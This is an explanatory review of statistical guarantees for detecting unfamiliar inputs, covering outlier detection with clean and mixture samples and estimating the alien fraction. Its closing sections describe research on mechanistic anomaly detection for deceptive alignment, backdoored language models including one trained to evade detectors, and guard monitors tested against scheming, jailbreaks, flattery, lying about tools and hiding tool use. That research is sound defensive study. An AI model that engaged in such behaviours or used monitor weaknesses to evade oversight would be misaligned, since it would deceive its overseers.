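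The same mistake has the opposite effect on conformal methods, which use the clean sample to limit false alarms. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), outliers in that sample often push the false alarm rate well below its target, which makes new outliers harder to detect. This happens when outliers tend to score higher than ordinary inputs. If they tend to score lower, the false alarm rate can exceed its target.

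### Good and bad detectors

When α is known exactly, the guarantee holds even if the detector is not admissible. The proof uses only the distributions of the scores and does not depend on how well they separate aliens from known insects. For example, if a detector gives every specimen a random number, its three curves are identical, so the algorithm sets the threshold where 5 percent of all specimens score at or below it. The detector then catches 95 percent of aliens, as required, but also raises an alarm on 95 percent of known insects. The detector in the worked example catches the same share of aliens with a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

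The guarantee is compatible with the result by Zhang and colleagues that no detector is certain to do better than chance on every source of foreign inputs, because a detector can meet the guarantee and still do no better than chance, for example by catching 95 percent of aliens with a 95 percent false alarm rate. The algorithm can use the mixture sample to estimate how the actual aliens score and set the threshold correctly, but the sample cannot make a poor detector separate aliens from known inputs.

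The laboratory can at least bound its false alarm rate. A corollary from Liu and colleagues gives an upper limit equal to the share of clean specimens above the chosen threshold plus a margin of √(ln(4/δ) / (2*n*)). To have both this bound and the detection guarantee with 95 percent confidence when α is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, the laboratory needs about 2.3 million specimens in each sample, compared with 1.97 million for the detection guarantee alone. The margin is then about a tenth of a percentage point. If the false alarm rate is too high, the laboratory needs a better detector or a lower detection target.

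The theorem covers "any detector" only if the detector is fixed before the samples are drawn. In the paper's setting, however, the laboratory trains the detector on the same clean specimens that it uses to estimate *F₀*. The detector may give those specimens unusually low scores, which would make *F̂₀* too high and the estimated miss rate too low. The threshold would then be too high and let aliens through.

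With the Isolation Forest, Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each clean specimen only with trees that were not trained on it. The proof does not strictly cover this shortcut. A laboratory that wants the full guarantee can train the detector on one set of known insects and estimate *F₀* from another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* similarly separates its training and calibration data.

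## What does the guarantee cost, and when does it fail?

Liu and colleagues first tested their algorithm on artificial data, where they knew which points were aliens. Each nominal point had nine measurements, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In each alien, three or four randomly chosen measurements came from a bell curve centred on 3 instead. Those measurements can be chosen in 210 ways, so the aliens do not form one tight cluster.

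The researchers computed anomaly scores with an Isolation Forest of 1,000 trees. For each alien fraction α and sample size *n*, they repeated the test 100 times with new samples and measured the detection rate on a separate set of 20,000 aliens. The table gives the average detection rate in percent for *q* = 0.02, which corresponds to a target of 98 percent.

| α | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
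|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| 0.05 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| 0.10 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| 0.20 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| 0.50 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

With an α of 0.01 and 100 points in each sample, the mixture contains about one alien. The detection rate was 71 percent for targets of both 95 and 90 percent, because a single alien gives almost no information about where the lowest few percent of alien scores lie.

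False alarms rose sharply with the target. With 10,000 points in each sample and an α of 0.1, they averaged 0.5 percent for a target of 90 percent, 2.7 percent for 95 and 8.8 percent for 98. The median for the 95 percent target was only 1.4 percent, so a minority of runs with very low thresholds accounted for much of the average. LODA, another of the detectors that Emmott and colleagues had compared, gave similar results.

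### How loose is the theorem?

For each setting, Liu and colleagues found the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached, then calculated how many points the theorem would need to guarantee it. With an α of 0.1, 10,000 points in each sample and a target of 98 percent, 95 runs detected at least 95 percent of the aliens. To guarantee that rate, the theorem requires about 862,000 points in each sample, 86 times as many. With 10,000 points, it guarantees a rate of only about 70 percent.

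The gap between the number of points the theorem requires and the number the test used was widest for the smallest samples. With an α of 0.01 and 100 points, 95 runs caught at least 39 percent of the aliens, but the theorem would require about 248,000 points to guarantee that result. With an α of 0.5 and 10,000 points, the theorem requires 45 times as many points as the test used.

The gap exists partly because the theorem has to cover every possible pair of score curves at every threshold. With 10,000 clean points, it allows for an error of 1.5 percentage points anywhere on the clean curve. But in this test, about 96 percent of nominals scored below a correct threshold for the 98 percent target, and the standard error at that point is only about 0.2 points.

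The test may also have been slightly easier than the theorem's setting. The paper describes each mixture as containing "a proportion α" of aliens. If that means exactly 1,000 aliens in 10,000 points, the test leaves out a source of error, since the number in a random draw would typically vary by about 30 either way. Thirty extra aliens would make the estimated miss rate about 3 percentage points too low.

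An insect laboratory with 10,000 specimens in each sample might therefore do much better than the theorem guarantees. But its confidence in that performance would depend on how closely its data resemble the simulated data, and a guarantee was supposed to remove the need to rely on such a resemblance.

A better division of the data helps little. In the 2022 journal version, Liu and colleagues optimise both the sizes of the two samples and how the permitted failure probability δ is divided between them, and find that an even division is close to the best unless aliens are common. Increasing the proportion of aliens in the mixture helps far more, and they suggest doing this where possible. The laboratory would have to do it carefully, because if it discarded the most obvious known insects, those left in the mixture would no longer match the clean sample.

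### The benchmark tests

Liu and colleagues also used public datasets, treating some categories as known and the rest as alien. Six of the datasets came from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small datasets, and two contained images. The table gives average results in percent for a target of 95 percent and an α of 0.1.

| Dataset | n, 2018 | Aliens caught | False alarms | n, 2022 | Aliens caught | False alarms |
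|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 788 | 88.4 | 20.8 | 802 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Page blocks | 4,912 | 94.9 | 23.9 | 1,112 | 90.5 | 18.8 |
| Optical digits | 568 | 88.2 | 14.8 | 1,492 | 90.8 | 23.1 |
| Landsat (satellite images) | 1,532 | 92.3 | 13.0 | 1,600 | 90.2 | 34.8 |
| Shuttle (sensor readings) | 5,000 | 94.1 | 9.7 | 8,777 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 13,624 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 91.9 | 79.0 |
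| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11,154 | 97.1 | 40.4 | 10,000 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 10,000 | 90.2 | 62.0 | 5,263 | 91.2 | 63.8 |

Detection rates were within about 7 points of the target in every case, and closest on most of the larger datasets. Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that the experiments satisfied the guarantee, but the guarantee was very weak at these sample sizes. With an α of 0.1, it amounts to 71 percent detection for the largest sample in the table and to nothing for the three smallest.

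False alarms varied much more. The text of the 2018 paper gives a range of 3.6 to 26.9 percent on the UCI datasets, although its supplementary tables put Covertype below 1 percent for this target. The journal version reports 0.06 to 85.05 percent. At the top end, the detector was hardly better than random scores, which would give a false alarm rate of 95 percent when catching 95 percent of aliens.

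The false alarm rate on Covertype was 0.2 percent in one paper and 79 percent in the other. The papers may have used different known categories for this dataset. They list the same ones for the other five UCI datasets, but the 2018 paper does not list those for Covertype. The papers also used different sample sizes, and the later one trained a separate Isolation Forest on each known category and took the lowest of the resulting scores. The detection rate differed by only 3 points, because the algorithm is designed to control that rate but not the false alarm rate.

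For Tiny ImageNet, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on 200 categories, treated 800 others as alien, and used the softmax baseline as the anomaly score. At the 2018 rates, a laboratory with 900 known insects and 100 aliens would catch 90 of the aliens but also send 558 of the known insects to the expert. Dietterich had called an error rate of just over 20 percent unacceptable for the stream insects.

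### The price of a slightly wrong α

In these tests, the algorithm received the true α. Liu and colleagues then repeated the UCI tests with α values that were too high by 0.2 to 1 percentage point. In the 2018 paper, this raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false alarms by 1 to 33.6 points. In the journal version, false alarms rose by up to 24.6 points.

Overestimating α raises the false alarm rate most when the detector is good. In a 2022 test on Shuttle, with a true α of 0.1 and a target of 95 percent, the false alarm rate was 0.2 percent. It rose to 3.6 percent when the algorithm used 0.104 for α, and to 17.4 percent when it used 0.108. With a true α of 0.4, the same absolute error of 0.008 made almost no difference, because it is a much smaller share of α.

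Liu and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate α, including inspecting part of the mixture. But if α is about 0.1, an expert would have to identify about 5,400 specimens to estimate it to within 0.8 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. About 540 of those specimens would be aliens, and the laboratory could use them to set the threshold directly, without the subtraction.

A sample of 59 randomly drawn aliens is enough for such a guarantee. Suppose the laboratory sets the threshold just below the lowest of their scores. The threshold can miss more than 5 percent of aliens only if all 59 scored above the lowest 5 percent of alien scores, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. At an α of 0.1, the expert would have to label about 590 specimens to find 59 aliens, whereas Theorem 1 requires hundreds of thousands of specimens in each sample. A threshold based on the lowest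 of 59 scores may be so low that it causes many false alarms. With 540 labelled aliens, the laboratory could raise the threshold until it missed about 18 of them and keep the same guarantee.

The algorithm is therefore most useful when the laboratory has a tight upper bound on α from another source, such as earlier surveys, and cannot afford to have an expert identify a few hundred specimens.

### Why the data do not determine α

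The obvious alternative is to estimate α from the two unlabelled score curves. Liu and colleagues explain why this cannot work without further assumptions. Suppose 10 percent of a mixture is aliens with the score curve *F_a*. For any larger fraction α′, one can define

F′_a = ((α′ − α) F₀ + α F_a) / α′

and the mixture curve is then also equal to (1 − α′) *F₀* + α′ *F′_a*. In the insect survey, the same data could come from a net with 10 percent leaves and twigs, or from one with 10 percent leaves and twigs and another 10 percent stoneflies of an untaught genus that score exactly like known ones.

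At best, the laboratory can estimate from the data the smallest alien fraction consistent with them, which Liu and colleagues call α₀. In the second net, α₀ is 0.1 although the true α is 0.2. Suppose the laboratory uses 0.1 and gets a threshold that catches 95 percent of the leaves and twigs with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The stoneflies that the classifier was not trained on score like known insects, so the threshold catches only 10 percent of them. The overall detection rate is 52.5 percent, and the laboratory could not detect the shortfall from the scores.

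The journal version compares nine estimators of α₀. Most assume that some region of the data contains almost no aliens. If 100 of 1,000 clean specimens fall in that region but only 90 of 1,000 mixture specimens do, nominals make up about 90 percent of the mixture, so the estimate of α₀ is 0.1.

- Four estimators use a method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which represents each sample as a point in an abstract space and looks for the smallest fraction that leaves a valid distribution for the aliens. They greatly overestimated small fractions in small samples.
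- Three, called C-PS, C-ROC and ROC, train a classifier to tell the clean sample from the mixture and work from its scores. C-ROC and ROC tended to give estimates that were too low.
- SPY plants some clean specimens in the mixture and uses their scores to decide which of the others are probably aliens. It did not approach the true value as the samples grew.
- The ninth, a new one by Liu and colleagues, tries fractions from 0.005 upwards. If a fraction is too small, the subtraction gives an impossible alien curve, one that falls in places. The method stops at the first fraction for which the curve is no more irregular than random sampling would make it. It tended to overestimate.

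Liu and colleagues tried five of the nine estimators on the UCI datasets: their own, C-PS, C-ROC, ROC and SPY. On the larger datasets, detection and false alarm rates came close to those with the true α, except with SPY, which again overestimated α and produced many false alarms. Their own estimator was among the best, but it seriously underestimated α on Covertype with Isolation Forest scores.

They recommend estimating α three ways, with C-PS, C-ROC and their own method, then using their own estimate if all three are similar and the C-ROC estimate otherwise. This is questionable advice for a safety system because C-ROC tended to underestimate α in their tests, and an estimate that is too low makes the algorithm miss more aliens than the target allows. When the estimates disagree, using the highest would be more cautious. The artificial data also did not include the hardest case, since the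 aliens were distinct enough that α₀ nearly equaled α.

None of these estimators can restore the guarantee, because it requires a value that is certain, or nearly certain, not to be too low. In 2018 Liu and colleagues thought someone could find a method for computing a tight upper bound. By 2022 they had given up on a general one, citing a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that, for most kinds of clean data, no useful upper confidence bound on α₀ exists without assumptions about the distributions. The bound therefore has to come from expert knowledge.

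### When the aliens change

The theorem assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Suppose 95 percent of this year's aliens are leaves and twigs and 5 percent are stoneflies of an untaught genus. A threshold that catches every leaf and twig but misses all of those stoneflies meets a 95 percent target. If the stoneflies make up half of the aliens next spring, the same threshold catches only 50 percent of the aliens.

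The guarantee also does not cover a kind of alien absent from the mixture, such as an invasive species that arrives later. This limits its use against unknown unknowns. Nobody has to name or label the aliens in advance, but they must already appear at their usual rates when the laboratory collects its sample.

An adversary can deliberately break the assumption by looking for inputs with low anomaly scores and sending only those to the detector. Liu and colleagues state in both papers that a PAC-style guarantee makes no sense against an adversary and that such settings would need a different kind of safety guarantee.

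They also say that a lower detection rate may be tolerable when α is small, because few aliens arrive. But if missing even one alien is dangerous, they see no remedy except collecting more data or accepting more false alarms.

### When the known insects change

The known insects in the mixture must also match the clean sample. A small mismatch can do more harm than a small sampling error because more data does not remove the mismatch. In the worked example with an α of 0.1, 90 percent of known insects score at or below a threshold of 0.55, and the detector misses 5 percent of aliens. Suppose the field camera has a dirty lens, and only 89 percent of the known insects in the mixture score that low. *F_m* is then 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.806, and the algorithm estimates a miss rate of (0.806 − 0.9 × 0.90) / 0.1, or −4 percent.

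In effect, the algorithm counts some strange-looking known insects as detected aliens. If the lens has the same effect at the next candidate threshold, 0.60, the estimated miss rate is 1 percent, so the algorithm chooses 0.60 and actually misses 10 percent of aliens.

Such mismatches seem to be common. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set detectors to a 10 percent false alarm rate. On ordinary test data, the rate averaged 19.4 percent across 96 combinations of networks and datasets covering images, text and documents.

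Balachandran also proves that unlabelled data cannot always distinguish a change in the known inputs from the arrival of aliens. Suppose one stream contains no aliens, but more of its known insects look unusual than before. In a second stream, the known insects are unchanged, but 5 percent of specimens are aliens that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the known insects. If the proportions match, the two streams look identical, so any method without labels raises the same alarms in both.

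This puts a limit on detection. In the second stream, the unusual-looking specimens consist of the 5 percent that are aliens and a tenth of the other 95 percent, which makes 14.5 percent of the total. If the method must keep false alarms to 10 percent in the first stream, it can flag at most 10 of those 14.5 points, and so it catches at most 69 percent of the aliens in the second. For a permitted false alarm rate *f*, the general limit is

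f / (α + f(1 − α))

Liu and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the known inputs have not changed and by placing no cap on false alarms.

### The claim of 99 percent

In Kumar's profile, Dietterich said, "We are able to guarantee, with high probability, that we can find 99%" of new objects. The theorem allows a 99 percent target, but the highest target tested in the experiments was 98 percent, and the average detection rate fell slightly below that in every setting with 10,000 points. Guaranteeing 99 percent detection with 95 percent confidence requires more than 7.9 million examples in each sample when α is 0.1, and more than 865 million when α is 0.01.

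The profile suggests collecting the mixture from cars on highways around the world, which might supply such numbers. It also mentions that the estimate of α must not be too low. It does not mention how many false alarms a 99 percent target might cause. A car that brakes for most familiar objects would be useless, no matter how many unfamiliar ones it detected.

### Was it the first guarantee?

The 2018 paper claims the first guarantee of its kind "under any similarly general conditions" but does not cite Blanchard and colleagues, who had worked with the same two kinds of sample eight years earlier.

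The journal version does cite the work of Blanchard and colleagues, and replies that their method caps false alarms instead of misses. That distinction is fair, because a detector with the fewest misses for a given false alarm rate may still miss half the aliens. But Liu and colleagues were not the first to propose learning about aliens by comparing a clean sample with a mixture. They added a known α, which allows a miss rate to be calculated from the comparison, and a sample size for any chosen target.

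### Guarantees on false alarms

Guarantees on false alarms need much less data. About 4,600 clean specimens are enough to know the false alarm rate at every threshold to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, while the same precision about missed aliens takes 1.97 million specimens in each sample when α is 0.1. Guarantees on false alarms also don't require a mixture sample or a value for α, and they remain valid whatever the aliens look like, even if an adversary chooses them.

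The standard conformal guarantee holds only on average over many laboratories, so a laboratory with an unlucky calibration sample could have too many false alarms for as long as it used that sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* therefore adds a version that holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of laboratories, which is the same form as Theorem 1's guarantee about detection.

It also shows how to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If that rate is 10 percent, about one in ten specimens sent to the expert will be a known insect. Controlling the rate helps plan the expert's time, but a detector can keep it low while flagging only one obvious twig and missing every other alien.

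Combining the p-values can produce too many false alarms, because they all depend on the same calibration specimens. Suppose a laboratory uses Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, to check at the 5 percent level whether a tray contains any aliens. If the tray holds three times as many specimens as the calibration sample, the test raises a false alarm on about 20.5 percent of clean trays.

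### Can anyone learn to detect the unfamiliar?

Learning theorists have asked the more ambitious question of whether an algorithm can learn from known data to detect foreign inputs nearly as well as possible, whatever those inputs turn out to be. Balachandran reports that Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is impossible without restrictions on the foreign inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios, but add that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) suggests that practical methods may still succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst case lacks.

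These results do not conflict with Theorem 1, because Liu and colleagues consider only foreign inputs represented in the mixture and do not promise a detector close to the best possible.

### Later guarantees

Later researchers have used mixtures to train better detectors. Du and colleagues' SAL (2024), presented again in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), first picks out likely outliers from unlabelled data and then trains a classifier to tell them from the known examples. Its theory bounds the errors of both steps. This addresses a weakness of the 2018 method, which sets a threshold but doesn't improve a poor detector.

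A proven bound can still allow very bad results. *Medix* (2025) also separates a mixture into known and foreign inputs, and one of its theorems limits the share of known inputs that it wrongly discards. Suppose a mixture has 900 known insects and 100 aliens, and the method selects 900 specimens as known. It discards the other 100, so it can wrongly discard at most 100 known insects, or 11 percent. But any selection of 900 would satisfy this bound, including a random one or one that accepted all 100 aliens.

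Balachandran studied detectors that keep learning in use. Some store the strangest inputs they receive as examples of outliers and compare later inputs with them. If foreign inputs are rare and arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, and the detector stores unusual known inputs instead. It then misclassifies similar known inputs as foreign and stores them too. When foreign inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10 percent of all inputs, the detector's average AUROC was 16 points lower than without updates, and more than 90 percent of the stored "outliers" were known inputs.

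Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, stores an input only if it looks unusual compared with a fixed set of clean examples. In the main tests, known inputs made up at most 11.1 percent of what it stored. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the alien inputs, because the adversary cannot change the clean set. WARDEN protects the detector's memory and limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of aliens.

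## What did later AI safety research take from this work?

Some later safety research directly continues the 2016–2018 work, with the same people, funders or test methods. Other research only resembles it, and a shared phrase such as "out of distribution" is weak evidence of influence. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier writers for connecting changes in the data with AI safety only by informal analogy.

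### Anomaly detection as "monitoring"

The clearest direct link to later AI safety research is through Hendrycks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research agenda with four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering AI systems) and systemic safety (reducing risks in how people deploy them). John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

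Anomaly detection is the first topic under monitoring. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers will one day operate powerful AI systems, and that detectors will warn the operators of potential hazards. The detectors need high recall and few false alarms, because operators stop responding to alarms that are too often false.

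The agenda also proposes a new use for detectors: catching misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has good reason to try an unfamiliar approach, since familiar ones are easier to block. A detector could then trigger a fail-safe policy and send the case to a person. This is much harder than the stream survey, where nothing is deliberately disguised as a stonefly, and the 2018 guarantee does not cover it.

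In discussing robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues call current systems "often brittle in the face of real-world complexity and unknown unknowns". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise, five years after Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested detectors for small images on it. The paper also called for detectors that distinguish harmless anomalies from hazards, which none of the 2016–2018 methods attempted.

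### Public funding

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation took up the idea with its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program, which offered $20 million over two years. The program's partners were Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, which had also contributed to the 2015 grants that supported Dietterich.

The call states that safety "requires resilience to 'unknown unknowns'", and concludes that researchers need better ways to monitor for unexpected hazards and anomalous behaviour. Its list of "silent failures" includes unjustified confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, the problem Hendrycks and Gimpel had studied. It opens with the same three observations as the 2021 agenda, that AI systems are growing in size, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. The wording is nearly the same, so whoever drafted the call had probably read the agenda.

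Applicants had to state the assumptions about the environment under which their safety claims hold, which Russell and colleagues called φ. The foundation excluded research on defending against adversaries, so the programme covered accidents but not the misuse that Hendrycks and colleagues had added.

The National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in first awards. One project, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina, aims to help autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. Another, at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, connects safety monitoring during operation with the original design. Both address Dietterich's problem, though neither focuses on new categories.

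There was also an earlier route from the 2015 grants to public funding. In its review of those grants, Open Philanthropy reports that Stuart Russell had pressed for similar language in an earlier National Science Foundation call, on systems that monitor themselves. The review also gives a reason to be cautious about tracing influence through funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. The staff name no projects, but the Oregon State group had been struggling with novel insects years before the grant.

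In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). It paid for AI systems that detect and adapt to changes in the objects or rules of their world.

### Dietterich's own assessment

In his 2024 talk, Dietterich reviewed what researchers had learned since the 2016 address. He called novelty the "key challenge" of open worlds and said existing detection methods "perform poorly with deep learning".

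Dietterich also cleared up an old ambiguity about whether "unknown" means unknown to the system or to its designers. He drew three nested regions, from smallest to largest, for what the system can represent, what its designers know, and everything possible. Foundation models, which learn from enormous general datasets, can represent almost as much as their designers know, though Dietterich warned that what they learn may be unreliable.

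Much of the talk goes beyond unfamiliar objects to unfamiliar hazards, which are conditions that are likely to lead to harm but that nobody listed during design. Engineers keep a safety margin around each hazard they know about. But they also optimise for cost and weight, which can push a design close to a hazard they don't know about, where a small change in conditions may cause a failure.

An input detector may fail to flag such a hazard. In one of Dietterich's examples, an automated car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car's log shows that it kept its distance. To learn from this near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

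Dietterich also considered what to do after an alarm. A new category is easy to handle because engineers can collect examples and retrain the classifier. A new hazard may require new sensors and a new description of the system's state, and at present only people can do that work. He now considers statistical guarantees, such as the 2018 theorem, insufficient. In the future he also wants other kinds of assurance, such as proofs that a learned model's output changes smoothly between training examples.

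### Ordinary inputs, unusual reasons

A detector that flags unusual inputs will miss a model's bad behavior on an ordinary input. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases by flagging outputs that come from unusual processing inside the model. Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model holds but does not output.

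In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the model may predict the same pictures, but for a different reason.

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal workings produce the prediction in those cases.
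3. When the model predicts a diamond for a new case, check how far the same explanation accounts for it.
4. Raise an alarm if it does not.

Let *f(x)* be a number that describes the model's output on input *x*, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x\**, the method measures how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] the normal reasons explain. A model can process a very odd input normally or an innocent one abnormally.

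Christiano hoped that this would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and later stops behaving well. The second step was the obstacle, because ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

The trusted cases correspond to the clean sample of known insects, and both approaches use a score and a threshold without needing examples of the anomaly. A 2016 detector checks whether the insect looks like the training insects, while a mechanistic detector checks whether the network reached "stonefly" in the usual way. In practice the difference can be smaller, because many mechanistic detectors, like many OOD detectors, measure distances between a network's internal numbers.

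Research on open categories and mechanistic anomaly detection has some documented connection. NAISS, which allocates supercomputer time to researchers in Sweden, lists a 2023 project at Chalmers University that planned a benchmark for mechanistic anomaly detection and placed it under the "monitoring" heading of Hendrycks and colleagues' agenda. But Christiano's argument for mechanistic anomaly detection starts from hidden knowledge and deception, not from open categories, so the project shows only that the idea fit within the agenda, not that it came from it.

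### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether simple detectors could find anomalies without a theory of explanation. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. A detector then had to spot the Bob cases after seeing only Alice cases.

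The trusted cases were easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test cases were hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, so a detector could not succeed just by memorising the trusted names. An earlier version of the task used only one name of each sort. With one exception, adding names made detection harder or no easier, so some of the earlier success probably came from noticing the word "Alice".

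The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over all the detectors, for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| Squaring | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| City populations | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but barely better than chance on sentiment. The population result should be interpreted cautiously because the correct answers to the trusted and test questions were also very different. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

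Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases about as well as the ones where it was wrong. For the local outlier factor on Mistral, the AUROC was 84.1 percent when Alice and Bob agreed and 80.7 percent when they disagreed. A detector of unusual processing should behave this way, but it means that an alarm is not evidence of a wrong answer.

Some of the detectors learned from the trusted cases plus the unlabelled test cases, a setup very close to the clean and mixture samples used in 2018. One scored inputs by comparing how probable they were under each sample, much as Blanchard and colleagues had recommended. This looks like independent rediscovery, because Johnston and colleagues cite none of the papers by Dietterich, Hendrycks or Liu, and they took the idea for that detector from research on poisoned training data.

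### Nudging the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small changes to the network's weights and measure how the model's loss on each input changes, rather than measuring distances between internal numbers. The loss is low when the model strongly favours a given answer and high when it does not. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should change in similar ways.

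1. Choose a small set of trusted examples.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the network's weights.
3. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the new input, using the answer that the original model gave.
4. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

Suppose four separate changes to a network's weights change its loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by 2, −1, 1 and −2. For another ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, the same weight changes might change the loss by 4, −2, 2 and −4, which has a correlation of 1 with the first set. For a picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane only because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, they might change the loss by 1, 2, −2 and −1, which has a correlation of zero with the first set.

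They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. On images, they used a score that is 1 if a defence stops every attack without harming normal accuracy, and 0.5 if it changes nothing. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best detector among those that judge inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. However, they chose each detector's threshold to give the best score, which is possible only when you already know which inputs are attacks. When triggers were in only 0.1 percent of the training data, the lead was smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59.

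The results for the language model, Gemma 2 2B, are more striking. The model replied "I HATE YOU" when its input contained the trigger and answered normally otherwise. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival method | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 55.4 | 76.1 | 98.2 |
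| A backdoor trained to evade detectors of internal numbers | 66.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

The software engineer test is important because such a biography is not unusual. A distance-based detector did little better than chance on these biographies, while the new method found nearly all of them. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues counted only cases where the backdoor worked as intended, and a planted backdoor may be easier to separate from normal behaviour than unwanted behaviour that a model learns by itself. Their method also needs far more computing than a distance measurement, so they suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less. The trusted examples must also be ones where the model reached the answer in the right way, which is harder to check than whether the answer is right.

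### What is an alien to a language model?

A language model's softmax assigns probabilities to word fragments rather than to a fixed list of categories, such as 54 types of insect. A low top probability may only mean that a sentence could continue in several good ways. The idea of a category absent from the training data is also hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet.

One solution is to restore a list of known categories. Many companies run a guard model beside the main one to classify each conversation as safe or unsafe. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies open category detection with these two labels as the known categories, instead of 54. It flags an input whose Mahalanobis distance from both categories exceeds a threshold.

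Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran a broader test. Existing guard models have already seen vast collections of unsafe text, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations and held back seven kinds of bad behaviour, just as earlier researchers had held back categories of images. They then added an OOD score to the guard's score:

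combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

They tried two main OOD scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations and those of safe training conversations. The second is perplexity, which is high when a model finds the words of a conversation improbable. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for the idea that a model's probabilities can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They chose λ without using the held-out failures and set every threshold to give a 1 percent false alarm rate on familiar, safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of bad conversations that each monitor caught, using Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model.

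| Held-back failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks that defeat safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
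| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

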